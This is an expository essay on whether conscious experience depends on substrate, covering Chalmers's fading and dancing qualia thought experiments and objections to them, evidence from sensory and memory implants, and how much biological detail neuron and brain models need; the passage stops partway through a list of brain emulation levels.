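Earlier arguments about whether experience depends on what a system is made of tended to end in a clash of intuitions. Block imagined giving the population of China the functional organisation of a brain, and thought it bizarre to suppose that the nation would then have a mind. The philosopher John Searle felt the same about an arrangement of water pipes. Chalmers replies that it seems just as bizarre for a hundred billion neurons to produce experience, yet they do. His thought experiments are meant to break this deadlock by showing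 that his opponents have to accept something much harder to believe.

### Fading qualia

If silicon can't support experience, there could be a being that has a chip in place of each of Chalmers's neurons and shares his organisation, but experiences nothing. Chalmers calls this being Robot and imagines a series of beings leading from himself to Robot.

In the first case, a chip replaces a single neuron. Tiny transducers convert the electrical and chemical signals that reach it into digital ones, the chip computes what the neuron would have done, and other devices convert the result back. In the second, chips replace two neighbouring neurons and exchange digital signals directly, so they need no converters between them. As the silicon region grows, biochemistry matters only at its edge, and eventually it doesn't matter anywhere. If glial cells, the brain's other main kind of cell, contribute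 to the processing, chips replace them too.

Every being in the series has the same organisation, so they all behave as Chalmers would. He pictures himself at a basketball game with a throbbing headache, watching players in bright red and yellow while the fans shout. Robot says the same things in the same situation but experiences nothing. The experience must disappear somewhere between Chalmers and Robot, either suddenly or gradually.

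If experience disappeared all at once, replacing one neuron would remove a whole field of vivid experience, and putting the neuron back would restore it. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe. It would be arbitrary for this to happen at one neuron rather than another, and one could replace the parts of that neuron one by one until the experience depended on a few molecules. He says no known fundamental law contains such a jump.

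Small changes sometimes have sudden, large effects. *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia* (Aides) gives the example of a vase hanging from a rope that someone cuts one fibre at a time, until the rope fails and the vase smashes. But the vase passes through every height as it falls, and Chalmers says that systems which respond sharply to small changes still go through intermediate values. If experience were like that, it would still fade, even if it did so quickly.

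The same reply applies to a mathematical example by Sebastián and Martínez, which Mogensen (2025) discusses in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*. In the example, the vividness of someone's experience, H, changes at the rate LH + H³ − H⁵, where L falls as the number of active neurons falls. As long as L is above −1/4, H can settle above about 0.7. Once L drops below −1/4, H can settle only at zero, so losing one more neuron can extinguish a vivid experience. Mogensen objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no reason to think that vividness obeys such an equation. Even if it did, H would still pass through every value between 0.7 and zero.

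The alternative is that experience fades gradually. Chalmers imagines Joe, who is halfway along the series. Where Chalmers sees bright red, Joe sees a tepid pink, and many shades that look different to Chalmers look the same to Joe. The roar of the crowd is a distant rumble to him, and his headache is only a slight twinge. Yet he exclaims about the vivid uniforms and complains about the noise, because he has the same organisation as Chalmers. If judging is a functional process, he also sincerely judges that the colours he sees are vivid.

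So Joe is conscious and rational, and he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers thinks this is very unlikely. Experience does fade in ordinary life, for example when someone falls asleep, but a drowsy person doesn't go on believing they are wide awake and having intense experiences. Dogs probably experience fewer colours than people, but they also distinguish fewer. In both cases abilities vary with experience, whereas Joe can still tell apart all the shades that Chalmers can.

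If neither sudden nor gradual loss of experience is credible, the assumption that Robot has no experience must be wrong. Chalmers offers this as an argument from plausibility and accepts that an opponent could choose to believe that someone like Joe could exist.

### Searle's patient

Searle describes a patient who remains right about his own experience as silicon replaces more of his brain. His experience shrinks until he realises that he is going blind. The doctors hold up a red object and ask what he sees. He wants to cry out that he can't see anything, but he hears his own voice, which he no longer controls, say that he sees a red object in front of him.

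Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could produce these new thoughts. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before the operation, when they helped produce thoughts about a red object. Searle can't say that the chips are producing the patient's horror, because he is arguing that silicon lacks a mind. If the patient is amazed or wants to cry out, his brain must be working differently, but the thought experiment assumes that it isn't. As Chalmers puts it, the patient's thoughts would have to change from "Nice basketball game" to "I seem to be stuck in a bad horror movie!" without any such difference.

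This seems a good reply. A defender of Searle would have to say that the same neurons, firing in the same way, amount to a different belief because some of their neighbours are now silicon. That is possible, but it is much stranger than the idea that silicon lacks qualia, and nothing in Searle's story supports it.

Searle also suggests that the chips might paralyse the patient or damage his abilities, but then the patient would no longer be an isomorph of his former self.

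### Vague boundaries

Critics have accused Chalmers of reasoning as in the sorites paradox. Removing one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, so by repeating the step one can "prove" that a single grain is a heap. In the same way, the critics say, Chalmers goes from the idea that replacing one neuron can't matter to the conclusion that replacing all of them can't.

Chalmers grants that there might be a continuum between full experience and none, but he doubts that anyone could be in the middle, because Joe, his example of such a person, would have to be so badly mistaken about his own experience. Mogensen agrees that this isn't a sorites argument, but he thinks that vagueness gives Chalmers's opponents an alternative to both sudden and gradual loss of experience.

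Suppose that a vivid experience of the basketball game is a certain pattern of brain activity, much as water is H₂O and not just any clear, drinkable liquid. The term "brain activity" is vague. Suppose that every reasonable definition sets a minimum proportion of parts that must be neurons, and that this minimum is always between 40 and 60 per cent. Then a system with 70 per cent neurons has brain activity and one with 30 per cent does not, but for one with 50 per cent there is no definite answer.

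Mogensen likewise says there is no definite answer to whether Joe has the original vivid experience. Joe definitely has no other experience in its place, so he isn't seeing pale pink. Mogensen compares him to a bronze statue of Aristotle that admirers replace bit by bit with gold, keeping its shape. At some stage it is unclear whether there is still a bronze of Aristotle, but there is never a bronze of anyone else. Joe therefore isn't the case Chalmers finds implausible, in which someone is definitely conscious and wrong about their experience.

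A vague boundary between having and losing experience may not avoid sudden loss. If the line could fall anywhere between 40 and 60 per cent of neurons replaced, there is no particular neuron whose replacement definitely ends the experience. But every way of drawing the line puts the end at some neuron. On supervaluationism, a standard theory of vagueness, a statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of drawing the line. It is then true that some single replacement ends the experience, although it isn't true of any particular one.

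Mogensen has a second answer for readers who find this suspicious. He imagines writing a sentence about someone's bright yellow socks over and over, pressing more lightly with the pencil each time. The writing gets fainter, but it still describes the socks as bright yellow until it becomes illegible. Similarly, whatever carries an experience in the brain might degrade while the experience continues to present the uniforms as bright red, until it stops altogether. A sudden end to vivid experience would then be no more mysterious than the sentence becoming illegible.

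Both answers face a problem if the surgeons replace the neurons in a different order. Suppose they replace all the neurons that carry visual information before any others. Joe would presumably lose his sight but keep his hearing and his headache. He would then be definitely conscious but wrong about whether he could see, which is the result Mogensen wanted to avoid.

To prevent this, Mogensen also needs to assume what he calls neural holism, the view that activity in one part of the brain is conscious only because it belongs to a larger pattern that combines information from many parts. Replacing Joe's visual neurons then makes it less clear that the larger pattern is brain activity, and therefore less clear that Joe has any experience at all. It doesn't just subtract vision from his experience. People blinded by damage to the visual cortex are different because their brains still form a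 larger pattern, which lacks only visual information.

Oddly, this implies that if the visual neurons made up a large enough share of the pattern, replacing them could make it indeterminate whether Joe's headache hurt, even though every neuron involved in the headache was untouched. Still, Mogensen has reasons to assume holism. It explains why the experiences someone has at one time form a single whole, it fits global workspace theory, and Chalmers himself accepts a version of it. Many philosophers who reject holism think that the back of the brain can produce visual experience locally. But local activity needn't be available to the processes by which people judge what they are experiencing, so these philosophers have less reason to believe that people are always good judges of their own experience.

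Mogensen also has to accept borderline cases of consciousness, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, find hard to believe. He replies that humans evolved gradually from single-celled organisms, and that a sharp boundary between unconscious and conscious ancestors would be incredible. He admits that both assumptions are controversial. If both are true, someone who already holds a biological theory of consciousness can keep it without accepting that Joe is massively mistaken, but Mogensen's argument doesn't give anyone else a reason to adopt such a theory.

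### Dancing qualia

Even if the fading argument works, it shows only that Robot experiences something. Robot might still see blue where Chalmers sees red. In that case the beings between them might see various shades of purple, and none of them would be badly mistaken, because they would be right when they said that a colour was vivid or that two shades looked different. Chalmers needs another argument, which he calls dancing qualia, to show that an isomorph has the same qualia.

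Suppose that Chalmers is looking at a red apple and that his silicon isomorph, in the same state, has a blue experience. Surgeons could turn Chalmers into the isomorph in ten steps, replacing a tenth of his brain with silicon at each. At least one step must change the experience noticeably, because ten unnoticeable changes can't add up to the difference between red and blue. For example, if red and blue were fifty just-noticeable differences apart, at least one step would have to cover five or more.

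Chalmers imagines two neighbours in the series, himself and Bill, whose experiences differ noticeably. Their brains are the same except that Bill has a silicon circuit where Chalmers has a neural one. For simplicity, Chalmers supposes that Bill sees blue.

Surgeons now build a copy of Bill's silicon circuit and install it in Chalmers's head as a backup. Both circuits receive the same inputs, so they stay in corresponding states, but a switch determines which one affects the rest of the brain. At first the neural circuit is in control and the apple looks red. When someone flips the switch, Chalmers becomes physically just like Bill, apart from a neural circuit that no longer affects anything, so the apple should look blue. Flipping the switch back and forth should make his experience alternate between red and blue.

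But Chalmers wouldn't notice anything. Both circuits send the same signals to the rest of his brain, so he wouldn't be startled, say that something odd was happening, or even lose his concentration. He could be staring at the apple while the colour he experienced changed completely, and he would still think it had looked red all along. He finds this even harder to believe than Joe's mistake. The same argument would work against absent qualia, with his experience alternating between vivid and faint.

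Chalmers adds that if qualia could change like this, they might be changing in all of us now. The molecules in our neurons constantly move and change while the neurons keep doing the same job. We assume this doesn't affect our qualia because we think we would notice, but someone who believes in dancing qualia can't rely on that. A biological theorist could answer that our neurons remain living cells throughout, and that only replacing them with something else changes the qualia. Chalmers thinks function is the only principled place to draw the line. A theorist who disagrees has to explain why being alive should affect how red looks.

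Chalmers acknowledges some gaps in the argument. It doesn't rule out tiny differences between isomorphs, such as a slightly darker red, because ten unnoticeable steps could add up to that. It doesn't directly cover an isomorph that runs much faster or slower than a brain, since its circuits wouldn't work together with the brain's, although one could adjust the speed first. Qualia at the unattended edge of vision might also change without anyone noticing. A person's qualia might depend on their past in a way that left no trace in their brain, and switching circuits wouldn't change that past. Chalmers considers all of these possibilities arbitrary or unlikely.

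### A change of experience and an experience of change

*Let's Dance!* argues that the dancing qualia argument confuses a change in which experience is occurring with someone experiencing a change. In this 1998 paper, van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima imagine a man called Bob with a switch that connects either his own visual cortex or a silicon copy of it to the rest of his brain. They call him CarboBob when he is using his own cortex and SiliBob when using the copy. CarboBob sees a red apple and SiliBob sees a blue one. Flipping the switch changes which of these experiences is occurring, but it doesn't follow that either CarboBob or SiliBob experiences a change.

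To experience a change, Bob has to compare what he sees now with what he saw a moment ago. Van Heuveln and colleagues suggest that people remember a colour by using some of the same processes that produced the original experience. If so, SiliBob uses the silicon cortex to remember the apple, and he remembers it as blue. His memory matches his present experience, so he notices no change.

They support this with a more extreme case, in which each flip of the switch instantly destroys Bob's whole brain and creates a copy in the other material. The new silicon brain would be physically the same even if the carbon one had never existed, so it seems odd to expect it to detect a difference between its own experience and that of a brain that no longer exists.

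Chalmers partly answers this by keeping the replaced region small, because if it were as much as half the brain, one could say that the switch creates a new person, who would notice no change. But the argument about memory would work even if Bob stayed the same person, as long as remembering red uses the replaced circuit. If neurons elsewhere store or recreate the remembered colour, SiliBob would have a red memory alongside a blue experience and still not notice the mismatch, which is what Chalmers finds implausible.

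If van Heuveln and colleagues are right about memory, Bob is wrong only about what he experienced before the switch, never about what he is experiencing at the moment. This is a much smaller mistake than Joe's. They conclude only that this argument fails to support organisational invariance, not that organisational invariance is false. Chalmers once thought dancing qualia was the stronger of his two arguments, but Mogensen reports that he now prefers fading qualia.

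Aides raises a different problem. If neurons are partly random, the two circuits could drift into slightly different states, and switching between them might produce a pattern that neither would produce alone. Bob might then notice a disturbance. But he could notice the same kind of disturbance if surgeons switched him between two neural circuits with identical qualia, so noticing one wouldn't show that his qualia had changed. The surgeons could also try to keep the circuits in the same state.

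### Whether introspection would detect the loss

Both of Chalmers's arguments assume that a rational, attentive person is generally right about their own experience. There are exceptions, such as people with Anton syndrome, who are blind because of brain damage but insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that these patients' reasoning is impaired, so they might believe almost anything, whereas Joe reasons as well as any healthy person.

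Block disagrees, as Mogensen explains. The processes Joe uses to judge his own experience give him the wrong answer nearly every time, and that could reasonably count as an impairment. Chalmers says that Joe is unimpaired because his organisation is normal, but this assumes that a normal organisation is enough for a normal relation to one's own experience, which Block disputes.

*Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* (Udell and Schwitzgebel, 2020) explains how introspection might fail. The philosopher Susan Schneider had suggested that people thinking of replacing their brains with silicon should do it gradually and check their experience after each step. If they noticed that part of it was gone, they could stop. If they finished without noticing any loss, they could conclude that silicon supports consciousness.

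Udell and Schwitzgebel illustrate the problem with a deliberately simple model of introspection. Suppose the brain has an introspection module that detects what a person is experiencing by sending signals to other regions and receiving signals back. One of these regions, B, normally produces the experience of thirst. Surgeons replace region B with a chip that returns the same signals. The person then sincerely concludes that they still feel thirsty, whether or not the chip produces any feeling of thirst.

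They don't think the brain really has such a module, but the same thing could happen with a more realistic process. They conclude that Schneider's test can't persuade the people it is meant for. Anyone who doubts what a fully silicon person says about their experience should also doubt what a partly silicon person says, because the same kind of chip influences both. People without such doubts don't need the test. Schwitzgebel (2025) makes the same point against Chalmers in *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* and says we should expect introspection to fail in exactly this sort of case.

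Our evidence that people judge their experience accurately comes from people with ordinary brains, in whom the experience occurs together with the signals that introspection uses. The thought experiment keeps the signals and leaves open whether the experience is still there. Similarly, if a mechanic disconnects a car's fuel sensor and sends the gauge a false signal for "full", the gauge will show a full tank even when the tank is empty. The gauge still works, but its past accuracy is no reason to trust it now.

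This is the most serious objection to Chalmers's arguments, but it has an unwelcome consequence. If Joe would say and believe the same things whether his experience was vivid or faint, then vividness itself, as distinct from the organisation that goes with it, makes no difference to what he believes about his experience. The same would be true of the rest of us, and we would be right about our own qualia only because human brains happen to pair the right experiences with the right signals. Chalmers thinks it is much more reasonable to suppose that experience and judgement are closely connected. A biological theorist can accept that connection in human brains without accepting that it would hold in silicon.

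### Whether a neuron can have a duplicate

These thought experiments assume that a chip could do everything a neuron does. Cao (2022) doubts this in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*. She argues that the brain uses many kinds of signal besides the electrical spikes that neurons send to one another, and that how it handles information is closely linked to how its cells stay alive.

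Nitric oxide, for example, can spread through brain tissue and influence neurons without passing through the usual connections between them. A single dendrite, one of the branches on which a neuron receives signals, can release transmitter locally with hardly any effect on the rest of the cell. Astrocytes, a type of glial cell, affect the connections between neurons, and in fruit flies they directly control some behaviour. A neuron's activity also changes how it responds in future, so a chip that matched it today could stop matching it later unless the chip changed in the same way.

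A chip could in principle simulate all this chemistry, but it would also have to keep up with the rest of the brain. Cao points out that simulating even one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation. The full simulation might therefore be physically impossible in the time and space available.

As Chalmers says, organisational invariance applies only to functional duplicates, and Cao agrees that her argument is compatible with it. But the principle could then be true without implying anything about silicon. If only living neurons can do exactly what neurons do, every functional duplicate of a brain will be made of neurons, and Chalmers's opponents can accept the principle without changing their minds about whether chips could have qualia.

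The chip may not need to duplicate the neuron exactly, though. The same neuron can respond differently to the same input on different occasions, so a chip whose responses stayed within that natural variation would arguably preserve everything that matters to the brain's organisation. Whether engineers could build such a chip depends on which details of a neuron affect what the brain does, which has to be determined by experiment.

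### How far the arguments reach

If they work, Chalmers's arguments apply to much more than silicon. He imagines replacing each neuron with a tiny person who does the same job, and then letting these people gradually take over one another's work. In the end a single person does everything, using written records of the state of every neuron. As long as the causal organisation is preserved among the marks on the paper, Chalmers thinks the system would have the original experiences. (The person doing the work wouldn't share them.)

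The clerk with the logbook keeps no record of the state of each component. To turn a brain into a system like his, surgeons would at some point have to discard the brain's internal organisation and keep only the relation between its inputs and outputs.

Suppose they did this in stages, first replacing a region of the visual cortex with a vast table that lists the correct output for every possible history of inputs. The rest of the brain would receive the same signals as before, so the person would still think, remember and judge normally. If it is implausible for Joe to be wrong about his experience, it is just as implausible for this person to be. So Chalmers's reasoning seems to imply that the table preserves the person's qualia, even though it keeps none of the region's internal organisation. Someone who thinks that visual experience depends on what happens inside the visual cortex will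 see this as a reason to doubt Chalmers's assumption about introspection.

But the surgeons would eventually reach the processes the person uses to judge their own experience. Once a table had replaced those too, the system would still say that the apple looked red, but it might no longer be judging anything. Chalmers's arguments rely on it being implausible that a rational conscious being could be so wrong about itself, so they don't apply to a system that only produces the right words. They give some support to the view that an emulation would have qualia if it preserved the processes behind judgement and report, but very little if it copied only a person's inputs and outputs.

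## What sensory implants and brain stimulation show

Surgeons already connect electronics to living nervous systems, and the recipients can describe what they experience. The devices are far cruder than the chips Chalmers imagines, and most work at the start of a sensory pathway, before the signal reaches the cortex.

### Hearing through a few electrodes

In a healthy ear, hair cells along the spiral of the cochlea turn vibrations into signals in the auditory nerve. High frequencies mainly affect the end near the entrance, and low frequencies the inner end. A cochlear implant bypasses damaged hair cells and stimulates the nerve directly through 12 to 24 electrodes (Kopsch, Plontke and Rahne, 2025, *Acoustic simulation of cochlear implant sound to approximate the perceptual experience*). A processor splits incoming sound into frequency bands and converts them into a pattern of electrical pulses.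 A hissing "s" mostly drives the electrodes near the entrance, and a deep hum drives those furthest in.

This discards a lot of detail. If twelve electrodes equally share the range from 70 to 8,500 hertz, which is nearly seven octaves, each covers about seven semitones. Two notes within the same band stimulate the same part of the nerve, so only the timing and strength of the pulses can distinguish them.

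People who are deaf in one ear can compare an implant directly with normal hearing. In *Close approximations to the sound of a cochlear implant* (Dorman, Natale and colleagues, 2024), ten such people listened to a sentence through the implant, then told an experimenter how to alter the same sentence in their good ear until the two sounded alike. The researchers chose these ten from a group of 30 because their final matches scored at least 9.5 for closeness on a ten-point scale.

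The implants didn't sound the same to every patient. About half chose a narrow range of frequencies, usually with some blurring, which suggests that speech sounded muffled to them. Others chose something much closer to the clean recording. One patient understood 90 per cent of test sentences through the implant, yet rated a blurred version with only frequencies between 400 and 1,000 hertz a perfect match.

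Patients with shorter implants had earlier chosen voices that were too high, which researchers call "Mickey Mouse" voices. A short implant doesn't reach the low-frequency end of the cochlea, so low sounds stimulate nerve fibres that used to carry higher ones. The pitch an electrode produces usually falls over the following months towards the frequencies the processor assigns to it, although Dorman's group has found upward shifts lasting three years. The electrode still stimulates the same part of the nerve, so the brain has probably changed how it interprets the signal.

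One man's cochlear implant reached only part of the way into the cochlea. Its deepest electrode lay where the nerve normally carries 957 hertz, but he matched it to a tone of 109 hertz, and he said that voices had never sounded too high, even when the implant was first switched on. Dorman and colleagues suggest that he heard pitch from the timing of the pulses rather than their location. So we can't tell how something sounds from the pattern in the nerve without also knowing how the brain interprets it.

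How well people understand speech is also a poor guide to how it sounds to them. People with normal hearing understand speech through a computer simulation of an implant about as well as patients do through a real one. But *The sound sensation of a pure tone in cochlear implant recipients* describes an experiment in which patients with one good ear rated such simulations as very different from how their implants sounded.

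Still, these patients hear, unlike Schubert's Bob with his captions. This suggests that where the information arrives in the nervous system matters, though an implant also delivers much more information than captions do.

### Replacing the eye's photoreceptors

The PRIMA implant replaces the light-sensitive cells that die in the centre of the retina in advanced macular degeneration. It is a silicon chip two millimetres wide with 378 pixels. A camera on a pair of glasses films the scene, and the glasses project it onto the chip in near-infrared light. Each pixel turns this light into current that stimulates the surviving bipolar cells, which normally receive signals from the light-sensitive cells.

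*Vision Restoration with the PRIMA System in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (Holz, Le Mer and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 38 people received the PRIMA implant. Of the 32 tested after a year, 26 could read at least ten more letters on an eye chart with the system's glasses than before the operation. Without the glasses, their average eyesight hadn't changed. Most could read letters, numbers or words at home, but a questionnaire found no improvement in daily life. The trial had no control group, and the manufacturer funded it and analysed the data.

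The glasses can magnify the image up to twelve times, which accounts for some of the improvement. When the researchers turned off the zoom and displayed test shapes directly, average acuity was 20/417, almost exactly the limit set by pixel size. This is good evidence that the patients were seeing what the chip delivered.

PRIMA gives patients less than natural vision, in ways that fit its signal. Natural colour vision depends on differences between types of cone cell, but PRIMA's pixels carry only brightness. *Brain–Computer Interfaces* reports that in the first small trial, all five patients saw white or yellow patterns where they had previously seen nothing. They can see these patterns alongside their remaining natural peripheral vision.

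### A colour outside the natural range

The "Oz" experiment kept the natural cells and changed only the pattern of activity across them. People have three types of cone, called L, M and S because they respond best to long, medium and short wavelengths. A single cone signals only how much light it has absorbed, so the visual system has to compare the three types to identify a colour. Any wavelength that stimulates M cones also stimulates L or S cones, so no natural light stimulates M cones alone.

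In *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025) partly got around this. They mapped the types of 1,000 to 2,000 cones in each of five people. They then tracked the eye's tiny movements and aimed 100,000 laser pulses per second at chosen cones. This produced a coloured square about as wide as a fingernail at arm's length.

When the researchers aimed the laser only at M cones, subjects saw a blue-green more saturated than any they had seen before. The researchers named it "olo". A colour-matching test supported the subjects' descriptions. Even the purest blue-green laser light was less saturated than olo, so subjects had to add white light to olo to get a match. When the researchers deliberately aimed each pulse two cones off target, subjects saw the laser's ordinary colour instead.

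A single green laser could also make people see colours from orange to blue-green, depending on which cones it hit. The light was the same each time, so the difference must have come from the pattern of activity.

Three of the five subjects were co-authors, and the other two worked in one of the laboratories involved but didn't know the study's purpose. Fong and colleagues also estimate that neighbouring cones captured about two thirds of the light, so more precise stimulation might produce an even stranger colour.

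### Spots of light from the visual cortex

Implants in the visual cortex bypass the eye and the optic nerve. Electrical stimulation there produces phosphenes, which are usually small spots of light. Most are white or yellowish, but some people have described vivid reds, blues and greens, or colours "from another world", according to *Playing the electric light orchestra*.

*Visual percepts evoked with an intracortical 96-channel microelectrode array*, by Fernández, Alfaro and colleagues, describes six months of work with a 57-year-old woman who had been completely blind for 16 years. Stimulating 88 of the 96 electrodes reliably produced phosphenes, most of them like pinpoints of light at arm's length. She also had spontaneous phosphenes, so the researchers checked that she could tell them from the ones caused by stimulation. A tone marked every trial, but in some trials no current followed.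 She reported a phosphene in 947 of the 1,000 trials with current and 23 of the 500 without. When the researchers stimulated several electrodes together, she could recognise some letters.

When the researchers stimulated two electrodes at once, she usually saw a single larger spot, so the phosphenes didn't combine like pixels on a screen. *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes similar difficulties in two patients with Orion, an implant that rests on the surface of the cortex. They couldn't see coherent shapes when many electrodes were active together, but could identify letters when the stimulation traced each outline from one point to the next.

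Few people have had these devices. Zhou and colleagues count six people with Orion (followed for up to six years), four with the type that Fernández used, and two with a wireless system of 400 or more electrodes. Seizures are a known risk. As of December 2026, Neuralink had not yet tested Blindsight, its planned implant for the visual cortex, in humans (*Elon Musk anunță că implantul cerebral Neuralink este aproape de lansare*, 2026).

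When stimulation made the neurons around an electrode fire more, Fernández's patient reported seeing something only about three quarters of the time. In one series of ten identical pulses, the nearby neurons responded each time, but she saw a phosphene only for the last four. Whether she saw anything must have depended on something besides the increased firing near that electrode, perhaps activity elsewhere in her brain.

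### Where the replacement stops

Together, these cases are strong evidence that visual and auditory qualia do not require natural receptors. Silicon can perform the function of a photoreceptor, and a person whose eyes no longer work can see light if current reaches the right part of the cortex. The cases also support the view that the quality of an experience depends on the pattern of activity reaching the brain and how the brain has learned to interpret it.

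Electronics can replace the photoreceptors and even bypass the optic nerve, but this doesn't show whether qualia would survive if electronics replaced the cortex too, until nothing biological remained. Theorists who think qualia depend on the brain's biology already expect the early replacements to work. Hardly anyone thinks that the retina itself experiences red, since people can dream in colour with their eyes shut.

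Even the cortical implants add activity to the cortex rather than taking over its functions. Their electrodes make living neurons fire, and those neurons release their own transmitters and affect other living neurons. Zhou and colleagues note that such implants require a functioning visual cortex. If consciousness depends on a global workspace, that workspace is still entirely biological in every patient described here. The same is true of any chemical or electrical process in the cortex that a rival theory might require.

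### The hippocampal memory prosthesis

The device that comes closest to replacing central processing is a prosthesis for the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that forms new memories. Ear and eye implants take their input from the outside world, but this device both receives signals from brain tissue and sends signals to it. *Extraction and restoration of hippocampal spatial memories with non-linear dynamical modeling* states that such a prosthesis has to re-encode signals from one brain region into signals for the next.

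Theodore Berger and colleagues tested a memory prosthesis in rats. They used chemicals to damage the connection that carries signals from one area of the hippocampus, CA3, to another, CA1. A chip recorded the firing of cells in CA3, used a mathematical model to calculate how CA1 should respond, and stimulated CA1 accordingly. *Memory Prosthesis* reports that the rats succeeded in less than half of the trials in a memory task without the chip, and in over 90 per cent with it. The model related incoming spikes to outgoing ones and didn't reproduce the chemistry of the damaged connection.

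This replaces a link inside a brain, but only a small one. The cells on both sides were alive, and the task measured the rats' memory, not their experience. People with severe hippocampal damage can't form new memories properly but still see and hear, so even replacing the whole hippocampus might not help answer the main question about perception.

The human version does less. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (2024), Roeder, She and colleagues worked with 14 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus for medical reasons. They recorded each patient's neurons during a memory task and derived a fixed stimulation pattern for each of five kinds of picture, such as animals and tools. They then stimulated the hippocampus with the relevant pattern while the patient looked at a new picture, and later tested whether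 the patient recognised it.

Memory changed significantly in 22.4 per cent of the combinations of patient and picture type, with improvements outnumbering declines by almost two to one. The patients' own hippocampal cells were still working, so the stimulation assisted them rather than replacing them. *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients* sets a stricter standard for a true prosthesis, which must replace the output of the hippocampus and associated regions, and no human trial has met that standard.

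### What a cortical replacement trial would have to measure

Suppose surgeons used a chip to replace the function of a patch of visual cortex that handles a small area to the left of where a patient is looking. Researchers would have to show that the patch's own neurons were inactive while the chip was running, since otherwise those neurons might be producing any experience there. With the neurons silenced and the chip off, the patient should be blind in that area.

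They would also need to know what signals the patch normally sends to the rest of the brain, and to check that the chip sends the same signals, allowing for how much living neurons vary from one occasion to the next. That is far beyond current technology, because even a patch a few millimetres across contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, while Fernández's patient had only 96 electrodes.

Researchers could test the experience itself with the method Dorman used to compare his patients' two ears. The patient would adjust a colour on the right, which her own cortex handles, until it matched a colour on the left, which the chip handles. Because she could see both colours at once, she wouldn't need to rely on a memory that the chip might have altered. The researchers could also switch between the neurons and the chip on some trials, only pretend to switch on others, and ask her to bet on whether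 anything had changed.

Suppose she noticed nothing and matched the colours perfectly. A functionalist would treat this as Chalmers's switch between neural and silicon circuits carried out on a real person, and say that her experience had survived.

A biological theorist would reply that the chip's signals guaranteed her answer, whatever had happened to her experience. Both sides readily believe PRIMA patients who say they see light, because those patients' cortex is intact. In this trial, however, the surgeons have replaced the part of the brain that the two sides disagree about.

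If she did notice a difference, the chip must have changed something that reaches the rest of her brain. It would then not be a functional duplicate of the patch, so the result would not be evidence against qualia in silicon. But it could reveal a detail that a working replacement needs.

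## How much detail models of neurons and brains need

Nobody can yet build a chip that could take over part of someone's cortex, but researchers can build computer models of neurons and brains, leave out some of the biology, and measure how well the models still predict what real cells do.

### When a coarse description can run on its own

A model that tracks only which neurons are firing is a coarse-graining, because it treats brains with the same firing but different chemistry as being in the same state. It can run on its own only if its present state, together with sensory input, determines which neurons fire next. If that also depends on the chemistry, the model will sometimes get the next state wrong.

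This condition has an exact form for Markov chains, which are systems that move between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on the present state. Suppose we sort the states into groups and track only which group the system is in. The groups form a Markov chain, wherever the system starts, if and only if all the states within any one group have the same total probability of moving to each of the other groups.

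An imaginary neuron is either quiet or firing, and its calcium is either low or high. The table shows its chance of moving from each of these four states to each of the others in one time step.

| Present state | Quiet, low calcium | Quiet, high calcium | Firing, low calcium | Firing, high calcium | Total chance of firing next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, low calcium | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
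| Quiet, high calcium | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Firing, low calcium | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Firing, high calcium | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

A quiet neuron has a 20 per cent chance of firing next whatever its calcium level, and a firing neuron has a 30 per cent chance of firing again. A model with only two states, quiet and firing, can therefore use these two numbers and ignore calcium.

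If we change the row for a quiet neuron with high calcium to 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5, its chance of firing next rises to 60 per cent, while a quiet neuron with low calcium still has a 20 per cent chance. We can then no longer work out how likely a neuron is to fire just from knowing that it is quiet.

The two-state model could use a quiet neuron's long-run average chance of firing, which is 42 per cent. It would then fire on about 38 per cent of steps, as the real neuron does, but with the wrong timing. The real neuron has a 48 per cent chance of firing again just after it goes quiet, but only a 34 per cent chance after a long silence, because by then its calcium is probably low. Adding calcium to the model would correct the timing. Adding a record of recent firing would also help, because it gives some information about the calcium.

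### McLean's argument against firing-only emulation

In *Is the mind a program?*, McLean uses the same test to argue against a practical form of computational functionalism, the view that a computer that fits on the Earth's surface could simulate a brain at normal speed and have the same experience as that brain. McLean says this requires a description of the brain that is simple enough to run, doesn't depend on anything it leaves out, and contains everything about the brain's experience. A list of which neurons are firing is simple enough, but he doubts it can predict which neurons will fire next.

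One of his examples is ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. Drawing on Cao's paper, he lists four ways local changes in ATP might affect firing. ATP carries waves of calcium between astrocytes, and these waves influence neurons. It breaks down into adenosine, which inhibits firing. Inside neurons, it is a source of cyclic AMP, which changes how they respond to some transmitters. Cyclic AMP also affects the calcium that helps control transmitter release.

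An emulation could also track ATP, but its movement depends on temperature, ion channels and much else, so McLean expects the list of variables to grow until the simulation is too big to run. He also thinks there was no evolutionary pressure to separate the mind from the details of its cells. Engineers keep software separate from hardware so that the same program can run on different machines, but brains have never needed that separation.

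A functionalist can reply that if a model can't predict neurons' firing from firing alone, it needs more variables. If ATP matters, then its level is part of the organisation that an emulation has to copy, and a silicon counterpart could represent that level as a number. McLean's argument is about emulations we could actually run, and he leaves the case of an unlimited simulation for later.

The argument has a gap even if it is only about what is practical. No coarse description passes the test perfectly, not even the description of a laptop as running a program, because a loose wire can change what the laptop does. McLean accepts that passing is a matter of degree, so we need to know how much worse a model's predictions get when it leaves out ATP. We can't learn that from a list of ways ATP could affect firing. When a reader raised a similar objection, McLean granted that the case for each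 mechanism is weak, but said there are so many that at least one probably matters. He may well be right, but adding a few variables for each neuron would increase the computing power an emulation needs without making it impossible.

### Levels of emulation

In their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom list eleven levels of detail at which someone might copy a brain:

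1. computing modules, with no attempt to follow the brain's anatomy;
2. brain regions and the connections between them;
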